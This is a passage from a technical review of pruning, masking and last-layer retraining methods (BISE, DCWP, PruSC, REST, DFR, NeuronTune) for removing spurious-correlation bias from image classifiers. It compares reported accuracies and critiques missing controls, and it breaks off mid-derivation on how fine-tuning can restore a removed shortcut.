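The second theorem suggests making the conflicting samples count for more while learning the mask. The simplest test uses data in which every sample has a label for the bias attribute. De Moura Matos and colleagues ran such a test with Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), a structured method related to FFW. It keeps FFW's frozen weights and probe penalty but learns the mask on the biased training set.

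On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, the vanilla model reached an unbiased accuracy of 88.9%. A mask learned with the ordinary loss raised this to 91.9%, and one learned with the reweighted loss raised it to 96.0%. Adding the probe penalty to the reweighted loss gave 96.1%. Reweighting therefore contributed about 4 of the 7.2 points gained, and the probe penalty almost nothing. The 3 points gained with the ordinary loss may come partly from how the mask was chosen, because De Moura Matos and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to select the best one.

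The mask also worked under a stronger bias. At ρ = 0.997, where only about 180 training images broke the colour rule, BISE raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8% without changing a weight. The results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 were mixed:

| ρ | Vanilla model | BISE mask, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47.18 | 55.38 |
| 0.98 | 33.42 | 42.80 |
| 0.99 | 26.89 | 23.14 |
| 0.995 | 22.03 | 21.94 |

At ρ = 0.99 the standard deviation over three runs was 11.42 points, so some runs found much better masks than others. BISE failed at ρ = 0.995, but a better subnetwork probably existed, because FFW reached 51.57% at the same bias ratio from a similar vanilla model, using 6,000 unbiased images. BISE had only about 250 conflicting images, and the reweighted loss counted each of them as much as about 1,800 aligned ones. A mask can easily fit 250 images without capturing what distinguishes the objects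 in general. FFW could also delete individual weights, which may explain part of the difference.

Labels for the bias attribute are often missing, so De Moura Matos and colleagues tried replacing them with guesses on CelebA. They trained a second network for one pass through the data, after which it should have learned little except the shortcut, and used its predictions as bias labels. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, compared with 89.7% with the true labels. The 87.5% is somewhat inflated because it averages the three best runs.

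### Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

Park and colleagues had already built a method around such guesses. Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP) prunes a trained network, and requires neither bias labels nor a description of the bias. It has three stages:

1. Train a separate, deliberately biased network and treat the training samples it misclassifies as bias-conflicting.
2. Train the main network in the ordinary way, freeze its weights, and learn a mask with a loss that emphasises the mined samples.
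3. Delete the weights that the mask switches off, and fine-tune the rest.

For most data sets, the biased network in the first stage learns with generalised cross-entropy,

$$\ell = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. A sample with $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with $p_y = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. Training therefore concentrates on the samples that the network already gets right, which early on are mostly those that follow the shortcut. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used a different procedure that combines predictions from many points in training.

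The second stage combines two losses, along with the usual sparsity term. One is a weighted cross-entropy that oversamples the mined images by a factor of 80. The other is contrastive, meaning that it acts on the distances between the network's internal representations. If $z_i$ is the representation of sample $i$, scaled to length one, the basic term for a set of samples $V$ and a set of partners $V^+$ is

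$$\ell_{\text{con}}(V,V^+) = -\sum_{i\in V}\frac{1}{|V^+(y_i)|}\sum_{j\in V^+(y_i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in V,\,a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

Here $V^+(y_i)$ contains the partners from the same class as $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss falls when a sample lies closer to its partners and further from the other samples in $V$. DCWP applies this term twice, first to pull each mined sample towards all samples of its class, and then to pull each aligned sample towards the mined samples of its class while pushing the aligned samples apart.

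The linear example shows why this could help. Before training, under a simple random encoding of the six features, two training samples of the same class have an expected cosine similarity of 0.70, where 1 means that two representations point the same way. The expected similarity between a training sample and a test sample of the same class is 0.17, because they reliably share just the true feature. A mask that removed the spurious features would give all samples of a class the same representation.

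Park and colleagues expected masks to be less prone than ordinary weights to memorising a few counterexamples, because mask training draws a new random mask at every step under a sparsity penalty. Fine-tuning then starts from the trained values of the surviving weights, whereas MRM resets them.

### DCWP's results and MRM's failure

Park and colleagues tested DCWP on Colored MNIST (coloured digits much like Biased MNIST), Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ). BFFHQ is a set of portraits in which the task is to tell young people from old and the bias attribute is gender. Its training set has 19,104 young women and old men but only 96 young men and old women. The table includes DisEnt, a method that trains on artificial mixtures of features from different images. Scores are unbiased accuracies, except for BFFHQ, where they are accuracies on conflicting samples only.

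| Data set | ρ | Ordinary training | MRM | DisEnt | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.995 | 62.36 | 60.98 | 86.74 | 93.41 |
| | 0.99 | 81.73 | 80.42 | 93.15 | 95.98 |
| | 0.98 | 89.33 | 89.31 | 95.15 | 97.16 |
| | 0.95 | 95.22 | 95.23 | 96.76 | 98.02 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 22.02 | 23.92 | 27.86 | 35.90 |
| | 0.99 | 28.00 | 27.77 | 34.62 | 41.56 |
| | 0.98 | 34.63 | 33.53 | 41.95 | 49.01 |
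| | 0.95 | 45.66 | 47.00 | 49.15 | 56.17 |
| BFFHQ | 0.995 | 52.25 | 54.75 | 55.50 | 60.35 |

DCWP led in every row and also beat EnD, which uses bias labels, though only by about half a point on BFFHQ. On CelebA, DCWP raised worst-group accuracy from 47.02% to 79.30%, while average accuracy fell from 97.80% to 94.50%. These scores come after fine-tuning with the debiasing losses, so they measure the whole procedure and not the mask alone.

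MRM, by contrast, always stayed within 2.5 points of ordinary training, and at ρ = 0.995 on Colored MNIST it did slightly worse than no debiasing. The linear example gives reason to expect this, because MRM learns its mask with ordinary cross-entropy and, in this comparison, used only the biased data. MRM improved considerably when Park and colleagues trained its mask with their own loss, even though it still reset the weights.

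Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *REST*, also found little benefit from MRM on coloured digits, with 43.5% at ρ = 0.995 against 45.7% for ordinary training. These results need not conflict with the large gain on digits that Wang and colleagues found when they ran Zhang and colleagues' MRM as a baseline. Wang and colleagues used much less biased data, and by their description the mask search also used out-of-domain data.

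### When the mining is poor

DCWP depends on how well its first stage identifies the conflicting samples. To test this, Park and colleagues replaced the specialised mining with an ordinary network whose training they stopped early. Precision is the share of mined samples that are conflicting, and recall is the share of all conflicting samples that the mining finds.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on conflicting samples | Unbiased accuracy |
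|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, usual mining | 85.97 | 74.89 | 35.99 | 41.56 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, simple mining | 19.71 | 79.53 | 29.75 | 36.21 |
| BFFHQ, usual mining | 30.61 | 31.25 | 60.35 | 79.60 |
| BFFHQ, simple mining | 20.18 | 28.39 | 56.90 | 78.20 |

Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.99 has 442 conflicting images. Simple mining found about 350 of them, but mixed them with more than 1,400 aligned images. Oversampling this collection mostly gave more weight to aligned images, which reinforce the shortcut, and DCWP lost about two fifths of its gain over ordinary training. It still scored slightly higher than DisEnt, which reached 34.62%.

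Even the usual mining worked poorly on BFFHQ, where it found only about 30 of the 96 conflicting portraits, along with more than twice as many aligned ones. DCWP still improved accuracy on conflicting samples by eight points. It can evidently tolerate a fair amount of mislabelling, though the mislabelling reduces the improvement.

A more basic problem arises when someone receives a fully trained network and wants to repair it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out that a network with nearly perfect training accuracy makes too few mistakes to use for finding conflicting samples. Their own ordinary networks were about 99% accurate on the training data, so they had to go back to earlier checkpoints to run DCWP. Once a network has memorised a conflicting sample, it classifies that sample correctly, even if it still relies on the shortcut for everything else.

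### Finding the groups by clustering

Le and colleagues propose Pruning Spurious Correlations (PruSC), which, like DCWP, prunes a trained network and then fine-tunes it. PruSC looks for groups in the trained network's internal representation and requires only class labels.

PruSC runs all training images through the network and groups them into eight clusters by their representations just before the final layer. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, PruSC treats that class as dominant there and images of other classes in the cluster as likely conflicting samples. For example, a blond man may lie among the dark-haired men because the network's representation depends more on gender than on hair. PruSC collects these images and adds others evenly from the remaining clusters to form a class-balanced set about a tenth the size of the training data.

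PruSC learns the mask on this set with cross-entropy, a sparsity term and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls an image towards images of the same class in other clusters and pushes it away from images in its own cluster, whatever their class. This breaks up the clusters that the bias attribute may have created. PruSC then fine-tunes on the same balanced set with ordinary cross-entropy.

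The approach works only if the clusters follow the bias attribute, as they did on CelebA. With eight clusters, labeling each person with the most common gender in their cluster was correct 97.32% of the time, although the network had never received gender labels.

Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, Le and colleagues used ISIC, a collection of skin images for detecting cancer. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in nearly half of its benign cases and none of its malignant ones. The researchers added patches to malignant test images to see whether a network would classify these images as benign. The table gives worst-group accuracies and includes DFR, which retrains only the last layer and requires group labels.

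| | Ordinary training | DCWP | PruSC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7 | 73.2 | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| ISIC | 34.4 | 45.1 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 91.5 |

The ISIC result is impressive because PruSC had no training example of a malignant case with a patch, while DFR received artificial ones. Average accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 86.1%.

DCWP did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues suspect that early mistakes don't reliably identify conflicting samples. However, researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own, and DCWP's CelebA score in this comparison is six points below the one Park and colleagues reported. The Waterbirds result is therefore stronger evidence that DCWP is sensitive to its mining and settings than that it cannot work on that dataset.

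PruSC needed the contrastive loss to find a useful mask. In a smaller network on CelebA, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% with this loss and 41.8% without it, after the same kind of fine-tuning. Surprisingly, replacing the clusters with the true gender groups lowered the accuracy to 84.8%, possibly because the clusters also pick up other attributes that correlate with hair colour, such as age or having a beard.

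Before fine-tuning, though, the PruSC subnetwork had a worst-group accuracy of only 43.7%, so the mask alone left most blond men misclassified. This result does not support Le and colleagues' conclusion that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only task-relevant features. The mask may have made the network easier to debias without removing its reliance on gender.

PruSC also has limits. Its results on CelebA were unstable and generally low with fewer than eight clusters, because each cluster then mixed more groups. Both average and worst-group accuracy fell when PruSC pruned more than 70% of the weights. It can also move errors from one group to another. When Le and colleagues grouped CelebA by age, worst-group accuracy dropped from 88.2% to 82.0%, with the losses falling on older people without blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose for the five other attributes they examined.

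### Training a sparse network from the start

In reweighted sparse training (REST), Zhao and colleagues train a randomly connected sparse network directly instead of searching for a subnetwork. At regular intervals, the procedure deletes the weakest connections and adds the same number elsewhere, which keeps the sparsity constant. Training uses a reweighted loss throughout.

REST therefore cannot show that spurious weights in an existing network can be identified. It tests a related idea, that a network with few connections has less room to learn a shortcut. It also requires knowing which samples are conflicting, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they identify them.

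They compared REST with RigL, an existing sparse training method that doesn't treat conflicting samples differently. The BFFHQ scores again cover only conflicting samples.

| | ρ | Ordinary training | RigL | REST | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.995 | 45.7 | 36.3 | 48.3 | 95% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.95 | 93.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 | 99.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 25.9 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 95% |
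| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 99.5% |
| BFFHQ | 0.995 | 41.8 | 50 | 63.5 | 99.95% |

Sparsity alone made the network worse on Colored MNIST and helped little on Corrupted CIFAR-10. REST's advantage over RigL presumably comes from the reweighting. The main results do not compare REST with a full network trained on the same reweighted loss, so we cannot tell from them whether sparsity contributed anything further.

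The gains over ordinary training at ρ = 0.995 are 2.6, 0.8 and 21.7 points on the three data sets. The paper's introduction gives 28.3, 9.9 and 23.7 points, which does not match its results. Only the BFFHQ gain is large, and some of it could come from a very small network using gender less without becoming much better at judging age. Random guessing would get 50% of the conflicting portraits right, while ordinary training gets 41.8%. Accuracy on the aligned portraits would help settle this.

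REST's scores also can't be ranked against DCWP's. At ρ = 0.995 on Colored MNIST, DisEnt scored 86.74% in Park and colleagues' experiments and 43.1% in Zhao and colleagues', although both groups describe a network with three convolutional layers of the same widths. A gap this large suggests that differences in data or tuning matter more than most differences between methods.

### Unbiased data can enter through the settings

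A method that learns its mask entirely from biased data still depends on unbiased data if someone uses unbiased data to choose among masks or settings.

| Method | What it does to the network | How it identifies conflicting samples | How the researchers chose the model or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISE | Prunes a trained one | Bias labels, or guesses from a second network | Best mask on an unbiased validation set, where available |
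| DCWP | Prunes a trained one, then fine-tunes | Mistakes of a biased network | Best unbiased accuracy on BFFHQ; reweighting adjusted to ρ |
| PruSC | Prunes a trained one, then fine-tunes | Clusters in the representation | Fixed settings, no group labels |
| REST | Trains a sparse one from scratch | Not specified | Best-scoring sparsity; reweighting adjusted to ρ |

Selecting the mask on unbiased data helps BISE only slightly on Biased MNIST. At ρ = 0.997, the last mask gave 88.3% and the mask selected on unbiased data gave 90.8%, both far above the vanilla model's 66.1%. PruSC comes closest to using biased data alone, although its standard settings of eight clusters and about half the weights pruned are among those that gave good worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

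On Waterbirds the effect can be much larger, because backgrounds in the validation set are balanced within each class and so don't predict the bird. Le and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on class-balanced images that PruSC had selected from the training set, and worst-group accuracy was 75.5%, about the same as before. They cite LaBonte and colleagues, who reached 92.6% with the same kind of retraining on class-balanced images from the validation set. Neither version used group labels.

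## Is pruning enough, or does fine-tuning do the work?

DCWP and PruSC prune a network and then fine-tune it on data that emphasise the conflicting samples, so either step could explain the improvement. In the experiments that separate the two, the reweighted loss helps more than pruning, though pruning adds some further improvement. A mask can also remove most of a bias's effect without fine-tuning, provided the vanilla model learned the task reasonably well.

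### Taking DCWP apart

Park and colleagues switched the parts of DCWP on and off on Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.99. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Loss used to train the weights | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.10 | 50.29 |
| Reweighted | 73.20 | 84.79 |
| Reweighted and contrastive | 79.28 | 87.96 |

Reweighting alone added 30 points, and pruning alone added 7. With both debiasing losses in place, pruning reduced the error from 20.7% to 12.0%. Pruning accounts for 16% to 26% of the total gain of 44.9 points, depending on the order in which the parts are added.

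Even the 50.29% reflects more than pruning. Park and colleagues learned that mask with the reweighted loss and used the ordinary loss only to retrain the surviving weights, so the mined conflicting samples had already influenced which weights survived. MRM, which learns its mask with the ordinary loss, gained nothing on the same data.

The exact shares may not apply elsewhere, because Park and colleagues chose an optimiser that lowers the baseline to make each part's contribution easier to see. In their main results, ordinary training reached 81.73% on this data set and DCWP reached 95.98%. They do not divide this total gain of only 14 points among the parts.

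On CelebA, pruning contributed a larger share of the gain in worst-group accuracy, about a third. Worst-group accuracy was 47.02% after ordinary training, 67.85% after fine-tuning the full network with the debiasing losses, and 79.30% when the network was pruned before this fine-tuning. Average accuracy fell from 97.80% to 95.89% and then to 94.50%.

### Why deletion might help the fine-tuning

A large network can memorise a few heavily weighted examples. In CelebA, it can memorise the 1,387 blond men, so that they add little to the loss, and still use gender to classify everyone else. A network with most of its weights removed has less capacity to do this.

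Sparsity is not enough to remove bias without the debiasing losses. Park and colleagues tested GraSP, a standard method that prunes before training, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a bias ratio of ρ = 0.95. With 90% of the weights removed, its accuracy was 44.21%, slightly below the full network's 45.66%. DCWP reached 60.24% at about the same sparsity in this comparison, although its accuracy in the main results is 56.17% at the same bias ratio.

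Stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights can also limit memorisation. Park and colleagues did neither, because they considered pruning a strong enough regulariser. Their unpruned network was probably trained without these methods too, in which case they compared a regularised network with an unregularised one. A better-tuned control might remove part of the 11-point advantage on CelebA.

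Pruning isn't necessary for good results on CelebA. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to samples that a first network misclassified, and 88.9% for Group DRO. Neither method prunes the network. Their set-ups differ from Park and colleagues', and both use group labels at some stage, so the scores don't show which method is best.

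### Keeping or resetting the surviving weights

Park and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning benefits from the weights learned before pruning. They trained a network on Colored MNIST for 2,000 iterations, learned the mask, and trained the remaining weights for 1,000 more. In a second version, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained them for 3,000 iterations, so the weights received the same total training. The reset network ended with lower accuracy. The one that kept its weights improved sharply within a few iterations of fine-tuning.

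This suggests that the trained weights are useful beyond the pattern of connections that the mask leaves. But the comparison may not be entirely fair, because Park and colleagues describe the second version as MRM with a debiased mask search and don't specify the loss they used to retrain it. If they kept MRM's ordinary loss, some of the gap comes from the loss and not from the reset.

In plots of the internal representations of test images at ρ = 0.995, the images clustered by colour before pruning and by digit after it, with no change to the remaining weights. This suggests that pruning alone had a large effect, but the plots don't show how accurate the pruned network was without fine-tuning.

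### How BISE learns its mask

BISE is a better test of the mask by itself, because De Moura Matos and colleagues report accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. The method gives each neuron or filter one score, $m_i$, and multiplies the neuron's output $h_i$ by an on/off gate:

$$\hat h_i = h_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\sigma(m_i/\tau) \ge 0.5\}.$$

The scores start at zero, which counts as on, so the search begins with the unaltered vanilla model. The Biased MNIST network has only 240 scores for 531,210 weights, and the CelebA network has 3,840 for 11.2 million. With so few scores, there is far less scope to create a new classifier through masking than if each weight had its own score.

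A gate is on exactly when $m_i \ge 0$, so the temperature $\tau$ affects only how the scores $m_i$ change during training. Since a hard step has no useful gradient, BISE uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the step when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient for a score then contains the factor $\sigma'(m_i/\tau)/\tau$. For a score of 0.1, this factor is about 0.25 at $\tau = 1$ and practically zero at $\tau = 1/256$. Training lasts 100 passes through the data, and the temperature halves every ten. As it falls, only scores near zero keep changing.

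The scores minimise

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r(\hat y, y) + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the reweighted loss and the second term penalises information about the bias attribute. The weights in $\mathcal{L}_r$ follow from two requirements. They must average one over the training set, and they must all be equal when the data are unbiased. With ten classes at ρ = 0.99, this is what makes one conflicting sample count as much as 891 aligned ones. On CelebA, each combination of hair colour and gender receives a quarter of the total weight, so one blond man counts as much as about 52 women without blond hair.

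For the second term, BISE attaches a single-layer probe to the encoder's output. The probe trains for 50 passes before the mask search starts, continues training alongside the mask, and trains for another 50 passes whenever the temperature drops. FFW's version of this penalty required unbiased data, because in biased data the digit predicts the colour. De Moura Matos and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the penalty over only the conflicting samples. In those samples, the digit rules out just one of the ten colours, so label and colour share $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits of information, compared with 3.21 bits in the full training set at ρ = 0.99.

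That solution depends on having many classes. With two classes and two attribute values, all conflicting samples in a class share the same attribute value, so among these samples the label completely determines the attribute. Penalising information about the attribute would then also penalise correct answers. De Moura Matos and colleagues do not discuss this case.

The penalty hardly affects accuracy, and its effect on sparsity depends on the loss. On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, it raised sparsity from 5.8% to 18.7% when added to the ordinary loss, but only from 18.5% to 20.9% when added to the reweighted loss, an increase smaller than the variation between runs. The gain in sparsity that De Moura Matos and colleagues attribute to the penalty is therefore clear only without reweighting.

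Reweighting doesn't explain why BISE works on biased data and FFW does not, because BISE's masks beat the vanilla model even with the ordinary loss. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran FFW on the biased training set, the resulting subnetwork had 80.6% accuracy, worse than the vanilla model's 88.9%. One possible reason is that FFW's penalty also applies to correct answers when the data are biased.

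### BISE before and after fine-tuning

After the mask search, De Moura Matos and colleagues optionally fine-tune the subnetwork for 50 passes over the same biased data, using the reweighted loss. The last column shows how much of the total gain came from the mask alone, before fine-tuning.

| Data set | ρ | Vanilla | Mask only | Mask and fine-tuning | Share of gain from mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
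| Biased MNIST | 0.99 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 78% |
| | 0.995 | 75.1 | 92.2 | 96.3 | 81% |
| | 0.997 | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 83% |
| | 0.999 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 60.5 | 11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 47.18 | 55.38 | 57.22 | 82% |
| | 0.98 | 33.42 | 42.80 | 50.53 | 55% |
| | 0.99 | 26.89 | 23.14 | 42.44 | None |
| | 0.995 | 22.03 | 21.94 | 34.18 | None |
| CelebA | – | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 86% |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 0.99, 0.95 | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 17% |

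In their abstract, De Moura Matos and colleagues say the subnetworks can "operate without modification". That fairly describes the results on CelebA and on Biased MNIST up to ρ = 0.997, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it holds only at the two weaker biases.

Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999 is the clearest case in which the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than pruning. The vanilla model was at chance, and masking out 85.6% of its parameters did not uncover a usable digit detector. Fine-tuning then raised accuracy to 60.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the model must have learned most of what it needed about digits from the 60 or so exceptions to the bias.

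BISE's fine-tuned scores on Corrupted CIFAR-10 are also within two points of DCWP's at every bias ratio, even though the two methods choose their masks differently. BISE removes whole filters and uses true bias labels, while DCWP removes single weights and estimates which samples conflict with the bias. Both emphasise the conflicting samples during fine-tuning. The similar scores could be a coincidence, but they would make sense if the exact mask mattered little once fine-tuning began.

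On Multi-Color MNIST, the mask mostly shifted the network's reliance from the left colour to the right. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 44.5% on digits where only the left colour was misleading, but fell from 97.2% to 88.8% where only the right colour was. Where both colours were misleading, accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%, still below chance, and fine-tuning brought it to 13.7%. Only about 30 of every 60,000 training images have two misleading colours, which leaves little to learn from. VCBA, a debiasing method that keeps the whole network, has a higher unbiased accuracy on this dataset, at 73.1%.

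De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that their masks work less well when several biases interact, and that fine-tuning helps but requires more computation. They have not yet tested BISE on data with many biases. They also accept that it cannot succeed if the vanilla model contains no unbiased subnetwork.

De Moura Matos and colleagues used validation data to choose the mask and, on Biased MNIST, also the learning rate for fine-tuning and the best fine-tuned network. Choosing the mask this way made little difference on CelebA, where the last mask in the search scored 90.1%, slightly more than the selected one. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 80.4%. They had no validation set for Corrupted CIFAR-10 or Multi-Color MNIST.

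### What fine-tuning adds to a good mask

Fine-tuning after a good mask may mostly repair the damage from pruning. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output using a mean and a standard deviation recorded during training. Removing filters changes the outputs of later layers, so the recorded values no longer match them.

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested a version of BISE that updates these recorded values during the mask search without changing any trained weights. On Biased MNIST, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.3% at ρ = 0.99, from 92.2% to 94.9% at 0.995, and from 90.8% to 94.0% at 0.997. Each gain is about three fifths of what full fine-tuning added. Updating the recorded values in an unpruned vanilla model should change very little, since they already describe the same data. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning in these cases probably has little to do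 with unlearning colour.

The mask didn't remove the colour information either. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a new probe on randomly coloured digits, and it identified the colour with 97.6% accuracy from the vanilla model and 82.1% from the BISE subnetwork. With the same final layer as the vanilla model, the subnetwork classified digits much better, even though it still encoded most of the colour information. With FFW, which penalised that information more heavily and had unbiased data, the probe's accuracy was 15.74% at the same bias ratio.

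### The missing control

To credit pruning with an improvement that appears after fine-tuning, one needs to compare the result with the unpruned vanilla model, fine-tuned by the same amount with the same loss. Park and colleagues ran this control on Colored MNIST and CelebA, but De Moura Matos and colleagues did not run it in their paper or its supplement.

BISE's mask-only training changed no weights, so the rise from 76.5% to 89.7% on CelebA is due to the mask and the loss that selected it. The fine-tuned results need to be compared with fine-tuning the unpruned model, especially on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the two strongest biases. There, the subnetwork was no better than the vanilla model when fine-tuning began, and the later gains of 12 and 16 points might have been just as large without pruning.

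The main results for REST also lack the control. PruSC has a partial version of it on Waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer on the images that PruSC selected gave worst-group accuracy seven points lower than the full method did. But the full method also fine-tunes the earlier layers, which could account for the difference.

Another useful test would be to prune neurons at random to the same sparsity and fine-tune in the same way, which would show whether it matters which neurons are removed or only that the network gets smaller. De Moura Matos and colleagues tried random pruning and accuracy dropped rapidly, but they did not fine-tune the pruned network.

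Even if fine-tuning the full network turned out to work as well, BISE would still have a practical advantage. On CelebA it removed 67.6% of the parameters and more than halved the computation needed to classify an image.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining gives an idea of how much bias can be removed without pruning the encoder. In Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues take a model trained in the standard way, discard its final layer, and train a new one on a small set in which every group is equally large. The size of the smallest group in the validation data limits this set to 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA. They train the layer on ten such sets, drawn at random, and average the weights.

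Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. The encoder did not change, so it must already have contained good features for the task.

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. The vanilla model's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds test images, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. That is close to the 95.5% of a model trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a model trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94%. These models were pre-trained on ImageNet, but the researchers found something similar without pre-training when they stacked an easy digit on top of a harder image and made the digit the shortcut. With the shortcut correct on 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the harder image almost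 as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

Retraining can remove a bias that no mask over the same neurons could. Suppose one neuron computes shape plus colour and another computes shape minus colour, with each feature equal to +1 or −1. If the final layer gives them weights of 1 and −0.2, the output is 0.8 times shape plus 1.2 times colour, so colour determines the sign of the output whenever the two disagree. Deleting either neuron leaves colour with as much influence as shape, but setting both weights to 1 cancels colour exactly. A mask inside the encoder might separate the features earlier, but if they are already mixed, adjusting a few weights is simpler.

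DFR involves some pruning, because Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that pushes weights in the new last layer to zero, which lets the layer drop irrelevant features. DFR also has an advantage over DCWP and BISE because it is given the group labels and balanced dataset it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training the last layer on held-out data worked better than reusing the training data.

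Retraining only the last layer has limits. When texture and shape disagree, ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture, choosing according to shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied DFR to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

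### NeuronTune

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) retrains the last layer and sets some of the encoder's outputs to zero before they reach it. This in effect prunes the connections from those outputs but leaves the encoder intact.

NeuronTune identifies the outputs to remove from the network's mistakes. For each class $y$ and each output $i$, it computes

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}(\text{activation when wrong}) - \mathrm{median}(\text{activation when right}).$$

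A positive value means the output is typically more active on misclassified members of the class. For landbirds, an output that responds to water would have a positive value, because the misclassified landbirds are mostly those on water. NeuronTune zeroes every output with a positive value for any class, retrains the last layer on class-balanced data, and repeats the process. It does not use group labels.

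Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of deletion with a control in which they retrained the last layer on the same training data without zeroing anything. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| | Vanilla | Retrained, nothing zeroed | NeuronTune | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 53.9 | 83.1 | 87.0 |

Here deletion accounted for most of the improvement on CelebA and about half of it on Waterbirds. A likely reason for the contrast with DCWP is that the retraining data were balanced by class but still skewed within each class, so a new last layer would probably learn the shortcut again unless deletion had removed it from the layer's inputs. DFR did slightly better than NeuronTune by removing the correlation from the retraining data instead.

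NeuronTune depends on held-out data to find the biased outputs. When Zheng and colleagues used the training set for this step, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which helps to expose the bias. CelebA's validation set is about as skewed as its training set, with blond men making up 6% of blond people in both. Held-out data probably helped there because the network had memorised many of its training images and so made few mistakes on them that would reveal the bias.

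The theoretical guarantee for NeuronTune is weaker than its experimental results. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a linear model and under certain assumptions, the method brings the network closer to an unbiased one. But it does so only by raising the weight on the true feature, and the total weight on the spurious feature stays the same. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is nearly noise-free, the true feature's weight rises from about 0.1 to 0.9, while the spurious feature's stays at 0.9. When the two features disagree, such a model would go from predicting the wrong label to favoring neither label.

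Zheng and colleagues also tested whether weakening the biased outputs is enough. On CelebA, they retrained the last layer on half of the validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3% when they multiplied the biased outputs by zero, 71.5% when they multiplied them by 0.2, and 73.0% when they left them unchanged. The last layer can compensate for an output at a fifth of its strength by making the corresponding weight five times larger, so retraining on skewed data can restore a shortcut that has only been weakened.

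## Can fine-tuning bring the removed bias back?

Fine-tuning can bring a removed bias back if the fine-tuning data still contain the correlation behind it. In the NeuronTune experiments, retraining restored a shortcut that Zheng and colleagues had weakened but not removed. Training the earlier layers too gives a network more ways to rebuild the shortcut, using weights that survived the pruning. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that blocked a feature without a pruning mask, so it applies to pruned networks only by analogy.

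### How a shortcut grows back

Suppose a mask has removed every weight that carries colour, and the network classifies digits by shape alone. It will be a little less accurate or less confident on the biased training images than before, and colour will predict part of the remaining error. Gradient descent adjusts the remaining weights to reduce that error. The deleted weights stay at zero, but any surviving connection that passes on some colour information will tend to grow.

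Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out how fast a removed bias returns in a two-layer linear model. The first layer turns an input $x$ into a representation $Wx$, and the second layer weights that representation by $w$ to make a prediction. The input has several core features, which the model should use, and one spurious feature $s$. Once the model has learned to use both, a fixed projection $P$ removes the direction of the representation that carries $s$, and training resumes. Although a projection differs from a pruning mask, both block gradients to the removed part while everything else keeps learning.

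Let $W_s$ be the part of the first layer that writes $s$ into the representation. After the removal, it changes at the rate

$$\dot{W}_s = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta s].$$

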